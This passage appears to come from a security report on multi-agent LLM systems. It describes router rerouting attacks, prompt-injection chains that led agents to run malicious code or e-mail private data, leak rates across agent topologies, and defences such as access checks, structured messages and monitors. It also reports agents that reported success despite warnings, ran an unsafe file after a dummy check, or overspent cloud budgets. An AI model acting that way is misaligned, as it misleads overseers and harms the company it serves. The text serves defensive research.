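The system labels each document with its owner when the document enters the collection. Before a search, ordinary code checks whether the user may access the collection. The system then filters individual passages and sends the model only those the user may see. If the model never receives a competitor's contract, a prompt injection cannot make it reveal the contract's text.

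Arceo and Narsing tested access checks on a system shared by three separate groups, or tenants, called finance, engineering and legal. Each tenant had 100 artificial documents. In each configuration, they made 300 attempts to retrieve another tenant's documents. Without access checks, 98–100% of the attempts returned at least one forbidden passage. With the checks, none did. They also made 90 attempts using prompt injections, which retrieved forbidden data 62–80% of the time without the checks and never with them.

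A correct access check should produce these zeros. They show that the code worked in this small test, but not that a company's labels and permissions will be right. The researchers' guarantee depends on the login system identifying each user's tenant correctly and on every document having the right owner. Both researchers work for Red Hat and tested OGX, the open-source framework in which they had built the system.

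The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the login server took about 14 of these, finding the tenant's document store took about five, and evaluating the policy took less than one. The model took roughly three to seven seconds to answer through an outside provider, so users would not notice the added delay.

Where the access check runs also matters. If a program on the user's computer calls the protected search, an attacker who controls that program can call an unprotected one instead. Arceo and Narsing therefore run the agent's searches and tool calls on the server. In their tests, this added about three seconds per request, far more than the access check itself did, and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load.

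Removing other tenants' documents only after a search keeps the data private but can leave the user with nothing useful, because those documents may fill most of the short list of best matches. When Arceo and Narsing filtered this way, the share of relevant passages among the first five results fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. They recommend databases that apply the permission filter during the search, which avoids this loss.

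If a clerk loses access to a supplier's contract halfway through a task, the contract's text may remain in the agent's conversation history. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing each tenant's history separately and checking permissions again at every turn, as the principle of complete mediation requires.

Access checks keep one user from reading another's data, but they would not have stopped EchoLeak by themselves, because Copilot retrieved files that the employee was allowed to read. Egress control limits where data can go after an authorised user's agent has read it.

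### A payment within the agent's authority

If the company applied all these measures to the accounts-payable application, each agent would run in its own microVM. The payment agent could connect only to the credential proxy, which could forward the agent's requests only to the payment service. The agents would never hold passwords, and searches would return only records that the clerk may read.

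A supplier sends an invoice for €1,150 for goods it never delivered. The purchase order allows up to €1,200, so the payment agent submits a payment request. The request goes to an approved destination, the proxy attaches a valid credential, and the payment service transfers the money. The sandbox does not block the payment, because the task legitimately needs every file, connection and credential involved.

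Agents can also cause large losses without an attacker. Thakker describes agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. A sandbox does not prevent such a loss if its rules let the agents reach the cloud provider and their credentials let them buy. The provider's account needs a spending limit, just as the payment service needs to check the delivery record and cap the daily total.

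Isolation makes the payment service's checks harder to avoid. An attacker who takes over the payment agent cannot copy the bank key and use it from another computer, so a fraudulent request still has to pass through the service.

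## Choosing which model handles a request

Models differ greatly in how well they resist attack, so an application's security also depends on which model reads a given text. If the cheap model that handles routine invoices in the accounts-payable application is easier to mislead than the stronger one, an attacker gains by making a fraudulent invoice look routine.

### Cost routing and security routing

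A cost router saves money by using the stronger model only when a request seems to need it. A small classifier gives each request x a score S(x), which estimates how difficult the request is or how likely the stronger model is to answer it better. The router then compares the score with a threshold τ:

- if S(x) < τ, the cheaper model answers;
- if S(x) ≥ τ, the stronger model answers.

With τ = 0.5, for example, a routine invoice that scores 0.3 goes to the cheaper model and a disputed one that scores 0.7 goes to the stronger model. The company sets τ on a sample of requests so that a chosen share, such as half, reaches the stronger model. The sample has to resemble real traffic. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) found that with a threshold set on general chat questions, about 98% of multiple-choice and school maths questions went to the stronger model.

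Security routing determines which models may handle a request, based on how sensitive the data is, how far the company trusts the input and what the caller is permitted to do. For example, a company might keep payroll data on a model in its own data centre and send supplier e-mail only to models that resist prompt injection well. A difficulty score does not help with this choice, because a one-line request for an employee's bank details is easy but highly sensitive.

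The most capable model is not always the most secure. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 open-weight models on ordinary tasks and on security tests that included harmful requests and prompt injections. Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model from Cisco, ranked first for security and ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth for security and fourth for usefulness.

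### Redirecting requests to the stronger model

Shafran and colleagues call the part of a system that decides which models to use its control plane. Control-plane integrity means that attackers cannot subvert those decisions by sending adversarial requests. For example, if a company wants at most half of its requests to reach the stronger model, an attacker who pushes the share above half violates control-plane integrity.

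The researchers tested this on four open-source routers. They used an automated search to find short strings of text that raised a router's score, then added the same string to every request. Between 73% and 100% of the requests that would have gone to the cheaper model went to the stronger one instead, depending on the router and the type of question. The answers did not get worse. Telling the router that a request was complex did not work well.

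The researchers then tried 40 of these strings on commercial routers whose workings they did not know, using 72 open-ended questions.

| Router | Requests sent to the stronger model before the attack | Share of the remaining requests redirected to it | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% | 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% | Not reported |
| OpenRouter | 4% | All with 9 of the strings, none with the other 31 | More than 8 times as high when all moved |

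They left out a fourth service, Martian, because in November 2024 it appeared to ignore the list of models they gave it.

These attacks mainly cost money. A customer who pays a flat fee can get the expensive model every time, or a competitor can run up the company's bill. A filter for unnatural text caught 97% of the altered requests to one router, with 3% false alarms. When the researchers changed the attack to favour more natural text, the same filter caught none. They suggest limiting how often each user can reach the stronger model, although an attacker could open new accounts.

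### Harmful requests that reach the weaker model

Redirecting a request to a weaker model is more dangerous than redirecting it to a stronger one, and it can happen without an attack on the router. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave five routers a set of 50 harmful requests, and four of the routers sent most of them to the weaker model. The three open-source routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the requests to the stronger model. Of the two commercial routers, both from Amazon Bedrock, the one for Anthropic's models sent 10% to the stronger model and the one for Meta's models sent about 69%.

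In the tests with open-source routers, the weaker model, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request. The stronger model, GPT-4o, refused them all when the user asked plainly, but complied with 60% when the user used persuasion techniques.

Kassem and colleagues think the routers had learned to choose a model by the topic of the request. The routers sent almost all coding and arithmetic questions to GPT-4o, even trivial ones, and harmful requests tended to resemble training examples that favoured the weaker model. Adding a few mathematical or coding terms to requests on other topics changed the routing decision 98% of the time.

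In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate attacks in both directions on the same family of open-source routers. They tested the dangerous direction with 250 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks. On its own, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 10.4% of these prompts, while the weaker Mixtral-8x7B did so for 76%. The table gives the most effective rerouting attack on each router.

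| Router | Requests redirected to the weaker model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 92.4% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Similarity ranking | 44.8% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| Language model | 35.8% | 40.4% | 50.8% |
| BERT classifier | 23.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% |

The first column counts only requests that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o. Attackers found it harder to redirect requests to a weaker model than to a stronger one, possibly because the text they add tends to make a request look more complex.

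### Why the average is misleading

Suppose a company sends 80% of its requests to a model that attacks defeat 10% of the time and 20% to one that they defeat 2% of the time. If attacks follow the same split, their average success rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

An attacker who controls the routing sends every request to the first model, where attacks succeed 10% of the time. The overall success rate rises only slightly because most requests already went to that model, but it rises from 2% to 10% for the requests that the company meant to protect with the stronger model.

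If the company reverses the split so that the stronger model handles more requests, the average attack success rate falls to 3.6%. An attacker who controls the route still succeeds 10% of the time, because their success rate depends only on the weakest model they can reach.

The measurements in *RerouteGuard* fit this arithmetic. After the attack on the matrix-factorisation router, 96.2% of all requests went to Mixtral. The formula predicts 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% = 73.5% harmful answers, and the researchers measured 73.4%. For the other three routers, the prediction is within four percentage points of the measured rate. Most of the extra harm therefore came from the weaker model's own higher rate of harmful answers.

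### A detector for rerouting attacks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also built RerouteGuard, a detector that checks requests before they reach the router. It pairs each new request with four ordinary ones, and a small neural network classifies the two requests in each pair as the same kind or different kinds. If most of the comparisons suggest an attack, RerouteGuard blocks the request. A check takes about 9 milliseconds.

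In the main test, the detector reduced the success rate of rerouting attacks from 86–100% to zero. Having the four routers vote on each request did not help, because the same added text caused most of them to misroute it.

In a further test with adaptive attackers, an attacker who could see the detector's scores still never succeeded. One who also had access to the detector's internal workings succeeded 26–32% of the time, compared with 86–99% without a detector. A company that keeps its detector private is closer to the first case, unless somebody steals or reconstructs it.

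These results provide little evidence about the more dangerous direction, because the researchers measured the detector's effect on routing only for simple requests pushed up to the stronger model. In separate tests, it recognised nearly all the altered multiple-choice, maths and open-ended questions, but none of the tests used harmful requests. The attacks also came from the same three methods the researchers used to train the detector. The paper gives the average false-alarm rate as under 2.5% in one place and under 4% in another. The detector misjudged about 4% of difficult but legitimate requests.

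### Where the 2025 findings stand

*RerouteGuard* reproduced the basic weakness on the open-source routers a year later, using additional attacks. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2025 attacks on current versions of the commercial routers Unify, NotDiamond or OpenRouter, so their current attack success rates are unknown.

Two later reports suggest that the problem persisted. *RouterArena* (2025), a public comparison of routers, reports that some of them have poor robustness. Azure's router had the best average rank but came ninth for robustness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company Adversa AI, in which a short phrase before a harmful question made GPT-5's built-in router choose a faster and less secure model.

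The models in these experiments are now old, but large differences between models remain. When Kurakin and colleagues tested swarm attacks, for example, Gemini 4 Argon resisted far more often than the leading open-weight models. If a company routes requests between such models, an attacker can still target the weaker one.

Routers are also limited for agents because they usually choose the model before the agent has read any outside text. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, calculated from recorded AgentDojo runs that even a perfect router of this kind would reduce harm by at most two percentage points compared with always using one well-chosen model. One model in those runs was already nearly perfect, which left little to gain. Routing might help more where several models have different weaknesses, but Bhatti and Vaddina could not test that with these runs.

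### Routing on trusted metadata

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) argues that a router should base its decisions on instructions the application controls and on validated metadata, such as the task type declared by the calling program. A router that reads untrusted text should not be able to relax its own rules. The paper adds that if a router is trained on its own past decisions, an attacker can also send requests designed to bias the next round of training.

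A company can follow this advice and still use a cost router. Ordinary code first works out the approved models:

approved = allowed for this data ∩ allowed for this input ∩ allowed for this caller.

The cost router chooses only among the models allowed for both the data and the user. Suppose an accounts-payable application has a cheap hosted model, a strong hosted model and an in-house model. The clerk may use all three, but the company allows only the strong and in-house models to read supplier e-mail. An attacker who manipulates the cost router can then move an e-mailed invoice between those two models, but can't send it to the cheap one.

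Experiments show that attackers can redirect routers that read the request, and that such routers can also misjudge requests when nobody is attacking them. SCRouter, the security-aware router that Zhang, Huang and colleagues built, recognised 99.6% of security-related requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones. None of these studies tested a router based on metadata, so the case for using one instead rests on reasoning.

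The metadata also has to be trustworthy. If an orchestrator fills in the task type after reading a supplier's e-mail, the attacker may control that field too. The labels used in information-flow control are a better source because code assigns them. However, routing rules based on these labels are coarse. Nearly every accounts-payable request contains supplier e-mail, so few requests would go to the cheap model.

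### Protecting every model in the pool

An attacker can aim for the weakest model, so every model that untrusted text can reach needs the same limits on tools, network access and data. A model with weaker limits is safe only if the router's rules reliably keep attackers away from it. A quarantined model without tools is a different case, because the system is designed on the assumption that an attacker may mislead that model.

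The same defence can work well on one model and badly on another, so giving every model identical filters may not protect them equally. In adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, for example, spotlighting worked much better on GPT-5 Mini than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company should therefore test each model together with its defences and judge the pool of models by the worst result.

The rerouting experiments support the premise that the weakest model determines the risk. Bhatti and Vaddina also found that defences affected harm more than the choice of model did. On one group of AgentDojo attacks, the strongest defence reduced harm with GPT-4o from 47.7% to 6.8%. Neither study compared a pool of equally protected models with an unequally protected pool, so the size of the benefit from equal protection is unknown.

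### When the approved model is unavailable

Many companies send all their model calls through a gateway, a program that holds the providers' credentials and applies the routing rules. If a model is overloaded or offline, the gateway can try another. This fallback keeps the application running, but it can undermine the security rules if the second model is easier to mislead or belongs to a provider that isn't allowed to see the data.

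An attacker might also trigger the fallback by getting many simple requests routed to the stronger model until its budget runs out. A gateway with a spending cap might then send everything to the cheap model, so an attack that raises costs could also weaken security.

The safer rule is to refuse or queue the request when no approved model is available. This rule is based on reasoning, and none of the router studies tested it. The closest evidence comes from Bhatti and Vaddina, who used recorded runs to estimate what would happen if a fallback model took over whenever an agent failed to flag an injection. The same attack raised or lowered the estimated harm depending on the fallback model.

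If the system refuses requests whenever the approved model is unavailable, an attacker who overloads that model can stop payments altogether. A company can reduce this risk by approving a second model in advance, from a different provider, under the same data rules and after the same tests. Invoices can usually wait an hour for either model to return, but a fraud check that must finish before a payment goes out may need reserved capacity.

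## How a compromise spreads between agents, and how to limit it

An attacker who cannot reach a well-protected agent directly may still reach it through another agent. In the accounts-payable application, outsiders can write only to the mail agent, but the payment agent acts on information from supplier e-mail. Permissions, tokens and sandboxes limit what each agent can do by itself, but the company also has to limit what its agents can cause one another to do.

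### Messages, shared memory and delegated tasks

Suppose the company has replaced the shared service account, and the mail agent can now only read e-mail, write summaries and save notes about suppliers. A fraudulent e-mail claims that supplier V-203 now requires payment before delivery. The claim can still reach the payment service, even though the mail agent has no access to it.

The mail agent may repeat the claim in a message, such as its summary of the day's e-mail. It may save the claim as a note in shared memory, where the payment agent finds it a week later while handling another invoice. The orchestrator may also read the summary and delegate a task, telling the payment agent to pay invoice 1047 at once.

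Whichever route the claim takes, the payment agent pays €1,150 for goods that never arrive. Checking each agent separately reveals nothing wrong, because the mail agent only read an e-mail and wrote some text, and the payment agent stayed within its narrowed authority.

A designer can find such routes by drawing the system as a directed graph, as Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) do in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from agent a to agent b if a's output can reach b. Let Priv(b) be the set of actions that b may take. The most that an attacker who controls a could bring about is then

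Influence(a) = Priv(a) ∪ Priv(b₁) ∪ Priv(b₂) ∪ …,

where b₁, b₂ and so on are all the agents that a can reach by following arrows. The mail agent's permissions do not include payments, but its influence does. This is an upper limit, because an agent along the way may ignore the attacker's text or lose it in a summary. A memory that every agent can read and write puts an arrow between every pair of agents, so it can undo a careful restriction on messages.

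Shared memory also makes a compromise last longer. Jing and colleagues cite work on an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which poisoned memory later helps an attacker steal data. They note that once memory is involved, the damage is much harder to undo than in a system with one agent. The company has to delete the poisoned memory and find every decision that relied on it.

### How a false error report led to running code

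Triedman and colleagues tested whether outside content could make a group of agents run an attacker's program. They used three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page, and the page led it to a malicious file. The program in the file would have given the attacker remote control of the computer, but the researchers had changed the agent that runs code so that it recorded the attempt instead of running the program.

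The malicious content imitated an error report. The agent that read the file passed the report on, and the orchestrator treated it as a sub-agent's report of a real problem. An orchestrator uses reports from its sub-agents to decide which agent to call next, so a false report can make it call an agent that the task does not need.

Each figure in the table shows how often the attack succeeded over about 60 runs. AutoGen appears three times because it offers several ways to choose the next agent. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator that keeps a record of the task, Selector's orchestrator keeps no such record, and in round robin the agents take turns in a fixed order.

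| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports averages of 45–64% for the five rows, but the figures in those rows average 49–77%, so the individual results are a better guide. All four models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

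By contrast, GPT-4o never ran the same kind of program when a user asked for it directly. Three older prompt-injection templates also failed almost every time. Triedman and colleagues therefore treat their attack as something other than prompt injection, although it fits the broad meaning of the term. The attack worked because no single agent had to agree to the whole harmful task.

Some agents recognised the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The agent that reads files then wrote a malicious program itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the agent to run it. In another CrewAI run, the orchestrator judged that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It tried this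 on a dummy file, noticed that this was not the file the user wanted, and ran the original.

These cases are anecdotes from a larger set of runs, but they point to a specific design fault. When an agent refused or gave a warning, the other agents received it only as more text to interpret, and no mechanism outside the models stopped the run in response.

Running everything in a container would not have removed the risk. In a separate CrewAI test with GPT-4o in every role, attacks stole personal data from inside the agents' environment 37% of the time when they came through a local file and 27% of the time when they came through a web page.

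### A leak that passed every access check

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a system with stricter access control. The system had an orchestrator and two sub-agents. The SQL agent turned questions about employees into database queries, and the notification agent sent e-mails. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. If the user lacked permission to see the private table, the SQL agent could not read it or even discover that it existed.

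The attacker lacked that permission but could put text in the public table. The attack began when a user with access to both tables asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The SQL agent, running with that user's permissions, read the attacker's text. It then retrieved the social security numbers and passed them to the orchestrator with an instruction to send them on, and the notification agent e-mailed them to the attacker.

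The access control worked as designed. It correctly found that the user was allowed to read the numbers, but no rule restricted who could receive them. The recipient check in FIDES would have blocked the e-mail, as would a rule that the notification agent may write only to company addresses.

Naik and colleagues tested ten attacks on five models. They wrote two versions of each attack, one that used the layout of the database and one that did not. The table gives the average number of user queries per successful leak, across databases of three sizes.

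| Model | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, no leaks with the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Hiding the layout helped only a little, and larger databases were not consistently safer. Naik and colleagues warn that one leak per 500 queries could expose the data within five days in a company of 100 people. That estimate assumes that each person makes one query a day, has access to the private table and retrieves the poisoned record. A leak would probably take longer in a real company, but an attacker can wait.

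The researchers then mixed the most robust model with the weakest. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the sub-agents, a leak occurred every 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, four of the six settings produced no leaks and the other two needed 84 and 250 queries for a leak. In the first arrangement, the weaker model paraphrased the attacker's instruction, so the stronger one never received the original, suspicious wording. A company therefore gains little from a robust orchestrator if a weaker model reads the outside text first.

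### Chains, trees, stars and meshes

How agents are connected determines how many others a compromised agent can reach, and through which ones. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. A ring is a chain whose last agent connects back to the first. In a star, every message goes through a central agent. A tree has several levels of coordinators, and a mesh has many direct links between agents.

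*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on all five arrangements. The attacker's text entered through an agent that read web pages or files, and the target was an agent that could run commands but received messages only from other agents. The tests covered three frameworks and three models, with 50 runs of each configuration.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, studied a different problem, in which confidential data reaches the wrong agent during ordinary cooperation. They ran 485 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. They started each task with two agents, then spread it across additional agents that had no permission to see the protected data.

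The table shows results from both studies. The attack column averages the results for harmful commands across the frameworks and models Liang and colleagues tested. The disclosure column gives the share of tasks in which a protected value reached an added agent, in seven-agent systems with no attacker.

| Arrangement | Harmful attacks that succeeded | Tasks that disclosed data to an added agent |
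|---|---|---|
| Star | 61% | 35.3% |
| Tree | 57% | 49.9% |
| Ring | 53% | Not tested |
| Chain | 49% | Not tested |
| Mesh | 48% | 44.1% |

The star was the arrangement most vulnerable to attacks, but it disclosed the least of the three tested for disclosure. Liang and colleagues think a central agent relays malicious instructions with little loss, whereas long routes and repeated exchanges give other agents more chances to reword or drop them. The disclosure ranking comes from LangGraph and depends on the software. When Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the test in AutoGen, disclosure fell to 24.7% in the tree and reached 37.5% in the mesh arrangements.

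The choice of model mattered more than the arrangement in both studies. Harmful attacks succeeded in 46% of runs with GPT-4o and 62% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged across arrangements. The rate of disclosure to added agents was 9–12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 57–66% with GPT-5 mini. A company should therefore not rely on an arrangement's security reputation alone.

Keeping the arrangement of agents secret offers a little protection. When the attacker did not know the arrangement and sent the text in every direction, attacks on chains, rings and meshes succeeded in at most 20% of runs. But Liang and colleagues could usually reconstruct the arrangement by submitting requests to the system and reading its answers, which a stranger who only e-mails invoices may be unable to do.

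### How disclosure can rise while propagation stays flat

Ogundoyin and Ikram report that disclosure to newly introduced agents ranged from 0% to 52.2% depending on the arrangement, but unauthorised propagation stayed between 84.3% and 86.0%. The figures include runs with an attacker, but the attacker's presence changed them only slightly.

The rate of disclosure to new agents counts only tasks in which protected data reaches an agent that the larger arrangement added, so it is zero by definition for the original pair. The rate of unauthorised propagation counts tasks in which the data reaches anyone who should not have it, including one of the original two agents.

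Suppose that in 84 of 100 tasks, at least one of a company's original agents receives data it should not see. The company adds five agents, and in 50 tasks at least one of them receives such data. If 48 of those 50 tasks were already among the 84, the number of tasks with any unauthorised recipient rises only from 84 to 86. In the other 48 tasks, the data had already leaked, and the new agents increased the number of recipients.

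A third measure, surface leakage, counts tasks with an unauthorised disclosure in any channel. It should therefore be at least as high as unauthorised propagation, but it stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the propagation figures. The differences between arrangements are probably more reliable than the absolute levels.

Checking only the final answer would miss many leaks. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite an earlier benchmark, AgentLeak, in which auditing outputs alone missed 41.7% of violations. In their own comparison of eight frameworks, tool inputs and outputs leaked the most, and answers to the user leaked much less.

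### Fixed rules on who may call whom

The most direct way to stop a compromise from spreading along a route between agents is to forbid that route. ControlValve, a defence from *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, limits which agents may call which others. If the accounts-payable application permits no route from the mail agent to the agent that runs code, a false error report cannot create one.

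The rules have to account for the task as well as the order of the agents. AutoGen's round robin runs agents in a fixed order, but attacks on it still succeeded in 60–100% of runs because the agent that runs code took its turn whether or not the task needed it. The system should leave that agent out when the request is to summarise a web page.

Such rules make an orchestrator less flexible, and it is useful partly because it can respond to surprises. Like the advance plans that Shavit tested, the rules are likely to block some legitimate tasks. They also don't stop a false claim sent along a permitted route, such as the summary that leads to an early payment.

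A company can impose these rules only on agents it runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems under one organisation, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If a supplier's agent sends invoices over A2A, the company can restrict what it accepts but cannot control which other agents influenced the sender.

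### Structured messages

Agents can also exchange fixed fields instead of free text. The mail agent might send the payment agent an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount, and ordinary code would reject anything else. The mail agent then couldn't pass on the claim that V-203 wants payment before delivery, because the message would have no field for it.

Liang and colleagues' tests on two real applications offer slight support for the reasoning behind the restricted answers in FIDES. Of 20 attacks, 17 succeeded. One of the three failures involved a trading system whose input was mostly numeric market data. The application turned the attacker's text into rows of figures, which left little for the next agent to follow, though a single case proves very little.

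Status reports should be handled the same way. In Triedman and colleagues' attack, the "error" was part of the file's contents. If the file-reading program had put one of a few fixed codes in a separate status field, the orchestrator's software could have detected that the read had succeeded. This remedy is untested, and developers would also have to stop orchestrators from acting on errors described in ordinary text.

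The payment service still has to check the values in the fields. Some work also needs prose, such as a supplier's explanation of a disputed delivery, which does not fit in three fields. The company may have to send such cases to a person.

### Removing data according to the recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram built RECONS, a filter that checks agents' output before it reaches another agent or tool. It finds protected values and changes only those that the recipient may not see. It replaces an account number with a different number in the same format, replaces a name with a pseudonym, and rewrites or removes a sensitive passage. For example, RECONS could let the payment agent see a supplier's account number but remove a note about the supplier's financial difficulties.

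| Method | Protected values that still reached someone unauthorised | Permitted disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a standard data-loss filter | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Removing every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Without any filter, 96.7% of the protected values reached someone unauthorised. RECONS leaked about as much as blanket removal did but kept far more of what agents were allowed to share (94.1%). However, that figure comes from few cases, since only 10 of the 405 test scenarios contained anything an agent was allowed to share. The paper also reports that 0% of permitted disclosures were kept when no filter was running, which is odd because nothing had removed them.

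In a further test, replacing the recipient check with a simple list of fields that could be shared with anyone raised leakage only to 29.81%, and the system still made every permitted disclosure. Most of the advantage over blanket removal therefore came from having a list of permitted fields. The recipient check should matter more in a company where agents have many different permissions.

Almost all the remaining leaks, 95.5%, were values that RECONS never detected. It missed far more sensitive prose than structured data, and 55.7% of contextual information, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, still got through. It also cannot identify a recipient for most kinds of output, including tool calls, so it applies a general rule there. On a measure of how well its changes preserved meaning, RECONS scored 83.5% overall and 69.1% for contextual information. Blanket removal scored 99.3%, but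 the researchers suspect text that reads smoothly can score well on this measure even when the useful facts are gone.

### Divided memory

Dividing memory removes the paths between agents that a shared store creates. The mail agent could write its notes to an area for unverified claims, which the payment agent cannot read. An employee or a program would check a fact before moving it to the vendor record. Jing and colleagues describe AgentSafe, which follows this approach by organising data in levels to reduce unsafe sharing.

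LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, while in AutoGen each message must include a value for it to be passed on. Ogundoyin and Ikram studied tree arrangements in which a protected value had to pass through at least one intermediate agent to reach an added agent. The value reached the added agent in 60.3% of LangGraph runs and 2.8% of AutoGen runs. The frameworks differ in other ways, so shared state may not explain the whole gap.

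AutoGen's figure is low partly because information got lost along the way, and a company needs some information to get through. Dividing memory gives each agent less context to work with, and someone has to decide what belongs in each area. It also would not have stopped OMNI-LEAK, because the user was allowed to read both tables.

### Watching the graph for signs of spread

A monitor can look for patterns across the whole system that no single agent would detect. According to Jing and colleagues, G-Safeguard checks the graph of interactions between agents for unusual patterns of spread. Liang and colleagues built a related prototype, T-Guard, and measured its performance and overhead.

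T-Guard first checks whether what an agent reports matches what it saw on the page. It then estimates how far suspicion should extend to the agents that depend on it. The estimate builds on a model in which each agent i has a contamination score Tᵢ from 0 (clean) to 1 (fully compromised). At each step,

Tᵢ(new) = Tᵢ + (1 − Tᵢ) × mᵢᵖ,

where mᵢ is the average score of the agents that send messages to i, and p is a number above 1 that reduces the effect of weak contamination. With p = 1.4, a clean agent that hears from one compromised agent and one clean one rises to 0.5^1.4, or about 0.38. If it hears only from the compromised agent, it rises to 1. When an agent's trust falls too low, T-Guard can stop it from changing important files or contacting other agents.

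T-Guard reduced the success rate of attacks from about 48% to 5.2%, a reduction of 89%. Liang and colleagues say that it blocked 94.8% of attacks, but this counts attacks that would have failed anyway. The prototype wrongly flagged about 3.6% of legitimate inputs, or roughly seven a day for a mail agent that reads 200 e-mails daily. It reduced the number of requests the system could handle by 8.2% and added 31 milliseconds of delay. Under heavy load, these figures rose to 11.2% and 58 milliseconds.

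The test used one framework and one model, GPT-4o, and the paper describes no attacks adapted to evade T-Guard. T-Guard's first stage is a detector, and adaptive attackers have beaten many detectors. Monitoring is still worth having alongside fixed rules, because it can prompt the company to quarantine an agent even when that agent uses only permitted routes.

### Whether more agents make a system safer

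Adding an agent can give the system another chance to catch an attack. Liang and colleagues found that two existing attacks succeeded in 37–77% of tests on single agents but never got a multi-agent system to take a harmful action. The comparison is uneven because clicking a malicious pop-up could count as success against a single agent, while the multi-agent test required a harmful action such as deleting a file. The protection disappeared when the researchers designed the attack specifically for the multi-agent system.

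In a closer comparison, Naik and colleagues attacked an SQL agent alone and then with an orchestrator above it, each time trying to copy private data to the public table. Attacks succeeded more often with the orchestrator in 11 of 15 combinations of model and database size, although Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted attacks better with it at every database size. For the more robust models, the differences come from only a few successful attacks, so the safest reading is that an orchestrator does not reliably protect against them.

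A checking agent is less useful if it fails on the same attacks as the agent it checks. Suppose an attack misleads the first agent 10% of the time and the checker misses 20% of those cases. The attack then succeeds 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time. If the checker uses the same model and reads the same misleading summary, it may miss nearly all of those cases, and the attack would still succeed close to 10% of the time.

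A checker that sees only a summary can miss what the summary left out, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, but one that reads the original e-mail can follow the injected instructions. A checker that reads the e-mail should therefore have no tools, and code should accept only "approve" or "reject" from it and enforce a rejection even if the orchestrator overrules it. For invoice 1047, a program that looks for a delivery record before releasing the money would be a better check than a fourth agent, because the supplier's e-mail cannot change its result.

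## Stopping an incident while it is under way

Suppose a faulty data import puts the wrong bank account number in supplier V-203's record, and an employee notices ten minutes later. By then, the payment agent may have read the record, scheduled a payment and passed the details to other agents. The company now has three jobs that it must complete separately.

| Operation | What it achieves | What it can leave behind |
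|---|---|---|
| Stopping a task | The agent takes no further steps | Sub-agents, queued payments and tokens that still work |
| Revoking a credential | Services refuse new requests that use it | Work that a service has already accepted |
| Undoing an effect | The company restores the record or recovers the money | An agent that can make the same mistake again |

OpenAI warns that ending a task may not invalidate a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. It advises companies to prepare for both.

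### Work that continues after a stop

Cancelling an agent's task often only requests that it stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that neither MCP nor A2A treats a cancellation as proof that the work has ended. In their example, an operator receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the local program exit, but the action still happens because a queue had already accepted the message that triggers it.

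In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, using small scripted programs instead of language models. Khan cancelled each run while a tool was busy and checked whether the tool's action still took effect. The action took effect in all five Python frameworks when the tool ran on a worker thread, which the framework could not interrupt, and in the JavaScript version of LangGraph even without a worker thread. An operator could therefore see "cancelled" on the screen just before a payment went through.

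Time limits had similar problems. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's Agent Framework, an action could take effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK was safer because it did not allow time limits on tools it could not interrupt.

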